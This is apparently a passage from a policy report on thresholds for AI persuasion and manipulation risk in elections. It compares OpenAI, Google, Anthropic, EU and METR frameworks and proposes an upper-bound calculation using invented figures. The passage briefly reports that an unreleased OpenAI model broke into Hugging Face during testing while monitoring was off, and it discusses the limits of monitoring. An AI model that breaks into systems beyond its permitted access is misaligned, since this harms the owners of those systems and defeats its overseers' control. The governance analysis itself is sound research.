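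*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to make the change while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of Brookings objected that it ignored people who may be especially vulnerable, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models approached them. OpenAI had rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it could release a model, so the timing is consistent with her worry but doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous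 than helping someone build a chemical weapon.

Manipulation has since reappeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The reasons Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* concern hacking, not persuasion.

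### Google, Anthropic and the EU

Google added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Version 3.1 keeps the level and still labels it exploratory. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures additional harm relative to a world without generative AI.

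Version 3.1 raised the recommended protection against theft of such a model, because thieves could remove its safeguards. Google decided against even stricter security, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to have some defences. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. Google applied this tier to weapons and to the risk of models escaping human control, but not to manipulation. A model that manipulates people enough to do moderate harm would therefore reach no level, and Google considers models that reach no level acceptable to release.

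Google's definition depends on harm, but its experiments measure changes in belief and behaviour. To estimate harm from those changes, an evaluator needs to know how many people will use the model in high-stakes situations and how long the changes last. Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation has a similar gap, because the company's simulated influence campaign involves no real people.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn. In the final version, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. CSET notes that they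 must consider a model's tendencies and conditions of use as well as its capabilities. Signatories must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

The code leaves signatories to write their own acceptance criteria and risk tiers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a template to help them, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's tier for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For harmful manipulation, the template has a blank, with a note that developers should define a measurable tier.

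### Relying on usage rules and monitoring

OpenAI's current approach rests on three premises:

1. The harm depends on who uses the model, on whom and how often, which no test before release can measure.
2. The developer can see misuse after release and stop it.
3. Harm from persuasion develops slowly enough that stopping it then is soon enough.

The first premise is largely right. The second is true of some misuse, such as a network of fake accounts run by one customer. OpenAI lists automated detection, human review and investigations among its monitoring tools, and these could find such a network but can't show whether it changed anyone's vote. They would also miss a slight political leaning in ordinary answers, which breaks no usage rule and could change more votes than deliberate campaigns. Developers can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

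Monitoring also depends on developers judging beforehand what needs watching. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, the relevant monitoring was not running. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that never tests persuasion could likewise underestimate how persuasive its model is.

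A defender of this position can reply that tests before release would also miss a campaign's later use of the model, and that developers can measure effects after release by withholding a feature from randomly chosen users. This is a good reply, but such an experiment requires much more than a search for misuse, and the third premise still fails when an election is a few weeks away.

### Gating release on capability

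The case for a capability gate starts from harms that people can't reverse or may never see. A country will rarely rerun an election, a developer can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download, and a shift of half a point in the vote could pass unnoticed. If developers wait for proof of harm, they will act too late or not at all. They can measure a model's persuasiveness in advance, so they should withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards once its persuasiveness passes a set level. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning for the risks it still tracks, recognising that a new kind of risk may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

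Critics can argue that persuasiveness is a poor guide to harm. A highly persuasive model that talks to 1,000 people about politics will change fewer votes than a mildly persuasive one that talks to 50 million. Persuasive models can also help correct false beliefs. And a release threshold restrains only the developers that follow it, while others can train a small downloadable model to be about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

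Exceeding a persuasion threshold could trigger safeguards, such as refusing to run covert campaigns, without restricting other uses or blocking the model's release. Supporters of these thresholds can also point out that persuasiveness is one of the few relevant quantities a developer can measure before release. This justifies testing it but doesn't establish which level should block a release, and any level chosen without considering exposure will be arbitrary.

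### Making duties grow with exposure

The third position ties a developer's duties to the number of people a model reaches and the uses the developer allows. The population effect depends heavily on exposure, which can vary by a factor of thousands. The developer also knows how many users it has and can limit what they do with the model.

Some existing rules already depend partly on how widely a system is released or used. When a model reaches one of Google's capability levels for misuse, Google considers the scope of the release in judging the remaining risk, since a small private release may be much less dangerous than a public one. The EU's rules on access to platform data apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users there.

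Even a small audience can matter a great deal. A campaign might need to persuade only a few thousand voters in one district, and a foreign government might target a dozen officials. The EU code's definition of harmful manipulation covers "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. Exposure can also grow faster than a regulator can respond. The developer of a downloadable model can't count its users.

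Regulators could partly address this by basing duties on permitted uses and forecasts as well as current numbers. Strict duties would then apply to a campaign tool in a close race even if it had few users. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already includes growth in a model's use among the factors developers should consider when identifying risks. For downloadable models, regulators would have to assume wide use from the start. Exposure is still the wrong measure when a handful of officials are targeted, and rules against covert manipulation seem more suitable there.

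### A model that beats expert persuaders

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, The Decoder reported. In typed conversations, AI systems have now moved people's opinions further than world-class debaters and professional fundraisers did. If a developer had set its release threshold at human-expert level, its models would have crossed it.

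On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these systems are clearly above Medium, at least in conversation. They do not reach Critical, because about half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it afterwards. It is unclear whether they reach High, because nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. It is therefore also unclear whether the old framework would have allowed OpenAI to release them.

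Nobody has measured harm to a population from AI persuasion, but existing studies could have missed an effect large enough to decide a close election. The three positions lead to different decisions about the next model.

| Position | What to do with a new model that beats experts | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and monitoring | Release it, ban campaign chatbots and look for covert campaigns | Misuse that the developer can't detect or stop |
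| Capability gate | Withhold it until safeguards bring its tested persuasiveness below the threshold | Evidence that its lasting effect is no larger than that of models people already use |
| Duties tied to exposure | Allow a small release with light conditions, and require political-bias checks and randomised holdouts before a mass release | More users, or permission for a riskier use such as campaigning |

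The capability gate is the weakest basis for a threshold. People can already use several models that are more persuasive than experts, so withholding one more would prevent little harm unless it was considerably more persuasive than the others. Usage rules take little effort and are worth having, but if they were the only measure, nobody would be responsible for finding out whether ordinary use shifts votes. Tying duties to exposure directs the most effort to the models that reach the most people, but it isn't enough alone either, because a regulator needs an estimate of the effect per person to know how much exposure is too much.

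### What an inconclusive result permits

Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot's ordinary answers about politics shift voters towards one candidate. With 1,000 people per group, it estimates a shift of 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −3.2 to 4.2. The result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the interval includes shifts as large as 4.2 points. If 40% of voters use the chatbot and 40% of a 4.2-point shift lasts, the electorate would move by about 0.7 points.

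The same result can't justify keeping the model off the market indefinitely, because the interval is also compatible with no effect and with a shift towards the other candidate. If failing to rule out harm were enough for a ban, a regulator could ban almost any new form of political communication. Even large companies running experiments on millions of customers often can't tell whether their advertisements work.

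Developers have sometimes accepted the burden of proof for other risks. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. METR describes the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as taking the same precautionary approach to biological weapons. Applying this approach to persuasion would restrict more legitimate uses. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a pathogen, but people ask chatbots every day for help with speeches, job applications and arguments about politics.

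False alarms would also harm people. A chatbot that refused every question about politics would score very well on a persuasion test, but voters would lose a source of accurate information. Chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories and helped California voters answer detailed questions about ballot measures. A missed harm, on the other hand, could mean that the wrong candidate governs for years or that people refuse a treatment they need.

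The strength of evidence required should therefore depend on what the precaution costs. A precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if:

probability of harm > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would make society 50 units worse off. A safeguard against covert campaigning would make it 5 units worse off, so the safeguard is worth having if the probability of harm is above 10%. Withholding the model would lose 25 units of benefits, so it is worth doing only above 50%. In the earlier example, a null result from a weak study lowered the probability only from 30% to 27%, which is still high enough to justify the safeguard but not withholding the model. A null result from a strong study lowered it to 4%, which is too low to justify either.

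People will disagree about how bad these outcomes would be, especially a changed election. But the calculation shows how the EU code can endorse both precaution where data are lacking and measures in proportion to the risk, because a poorly understood risk can justify inexpensive safeguards and further tests long before it justifies a ban.

The developer should be responsible for narrowing the uncertainty about a model's persuasive effect, because it has the model, the usage data and the money for a large study. But it should not also choose the largest acceptable effect. Anyone who wants a model withheld completely should have to give a stronger reason than the possibility that a weak study missed an effect.

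### A threshold based on the largest plausible effect

Regulators could require a developer to show that the largest plausible effect on the population is below a limit. This would follow a recommendation from AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, which favours risk tiers that connect a dangerous capability to the harm expected from it. AIGI notes that nuclear safety and aviation already rely on quantitative risk models. For elections, the calculation could be:

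upper bound = sum over uses of (highest plausible exposure × upper limit of the effect × highest plausible share that lasts)

The upper limit of the effect comes from the confidence interval in a randomised study, so a small study gives a high upper limit. A developer could therefore no longer benefit from running a test too weak to detect an effect.

The numbers in this example are invented. A public body has set the limit at 0.5% of voters switching to one candidate, which would protect races decided by one point. The developer considers two uses of its model and assumes that 20–40% of any immediate effect lasts until election day.

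| Use | Share of voters exposed | Immediate effect (90% interval) | Upper bound on the population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots run by campaigns | 1–4% | 6.0 points (4.5 to 7.5) | 0.04 × 7.5 × 0.40 = 0.12 points |
| Ordinary answers about politics | 20–40% | 0.5 points (−0.5 to 1.5) | 0.40 × 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.24 points |
| Total | | | 0.36 points |

The total is below 0.5 points, so the model passes. The calculation assumes that every campaign chatbot and the leaning of ordinary answers favour the same candidate, which is the worst case for direction. Using the middle of each range would give about 0.09 points.

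The effect of the ordinary answers is not statistically significant here or in the study with 1,000 people per group, but an interval as narrow as −0.5 to 1.5 requires about 13,500 people per group. With the smaller study's upper limit of 4.2 points, the total bound would be 0.79 and the model would fail. The developer could then run a larger study instead of abandoning the release.

The verdict also depends on the assumptions about how quickly the effect fades and how much of it spreads to other people. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, and using that figure instead of 40% would raise the bound to 0.51. The effects of conversations in the last days before the vote would hardly have faded. With the 40% figure, the bound would be 0.58 if every exposed voter passed 60% of the effect to one other person, as Nickerson found for turnout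 within households. The public body should therefore set the assumptions about fading and spillover, because a developer could otherwise pass by choosing convenient ones.

A model that fails needs a remedy, but not necessarily a ban. If the developer prohibited campaign chatbots and could show that this kept their reach to 1% of voters, the bound would fall from 0.36 to 0.27. The model would then pass with either the slower fading (0.38) or the spillover (0.43), but not with both (0.62). For the model to pass with both, the developer would have to reduce the political leaning of its ordinary answers or measure that leaning more precisely. The calculation can therefore show how much usage rules lower the bound and when they are not enough.

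Combining the highest value of every factor probably overstates the risk, because the factors are unlikely to all be that high at once. An evaluator could instead draw a random value from each factor's range, repeat this many times, and use the estimate that only 5% of the results exceed. But this requires knowing how likely each value is, and nobody knows this for exposure or spillover. Using the highest values is simpler, more cautious and easier for outsiders to check.

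A limit on each model's effect also doesn't limit the total effect of all models. Three developers with bounds of 0.36 points each could together shift the vote by more than a point if all their models leaned the same way. Comparing each model only with its predecessors creates a similar problem. Google considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk of a release, which makes sense for a single decision. But if each of five generations adds a lasting 0.2 points and every developer considers that negligible, the total is one point. A regulator would need to add up effects across the market and measure them against a fixed baseline.

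The example covers only votes. A developer could do the same calculation for a particular false belief or for turnout, with a separate limit for each. It should also report whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Manipulative techniques need their own limit, since they are a process harm even when they change no votes. The formula can't yet be used for a slow loss of trust, because nobody has an estimate of the effect per person. AIGI recommends systematic qualitative analysis when a risk can't be quantified, which here could mean describing how trust might decline and which early signs to look for.

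### When to test again

The bound is valid only while its assumptions hold, so the developer should state in advance what would make it repeat the assessment. Google and OpenAI already reassess models after certain changes in capability or use, and the EU code requires monitoring after release. For the model in the example, the triggers could be:

- **More exposure.** Ordinary political use passes 40% of voters, or campaign chatbots reach more than 4%. With everything else unchanged, the bound would not reach 0.5 until ordinary use passed 63% or campaign use passed 8.7%, so the developer would have some time to respond.
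- **A more persuasive or more partisan model.** An update raises the effect in a short test, or changes which side the political answers favour.
- **A new use.** The developer adds long-term memory, lets the model send messages by itself or allows campaigns to use it.
- **New evidence about fading.** A study finds that repeated conversations keep more than 40% of the effect alive.
- **An approaching national election.** The developer updates its exposure figures early enough to change the safeguards before people vote.

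The developer could check the bound directly with a randomised holdout. Before a vote, it would give a random group of users a version of the model that refers political questions to an official voter guide. In the example, the bound implies that ordinary answers leave users at most 0.6 points (1.5 points × 40%) further towards one candidate on election day. With about 109,000 survey respondents per group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lay above 0.6 points, the developer would have to treat the model as over its bound, whatever the pre-release tests had found.
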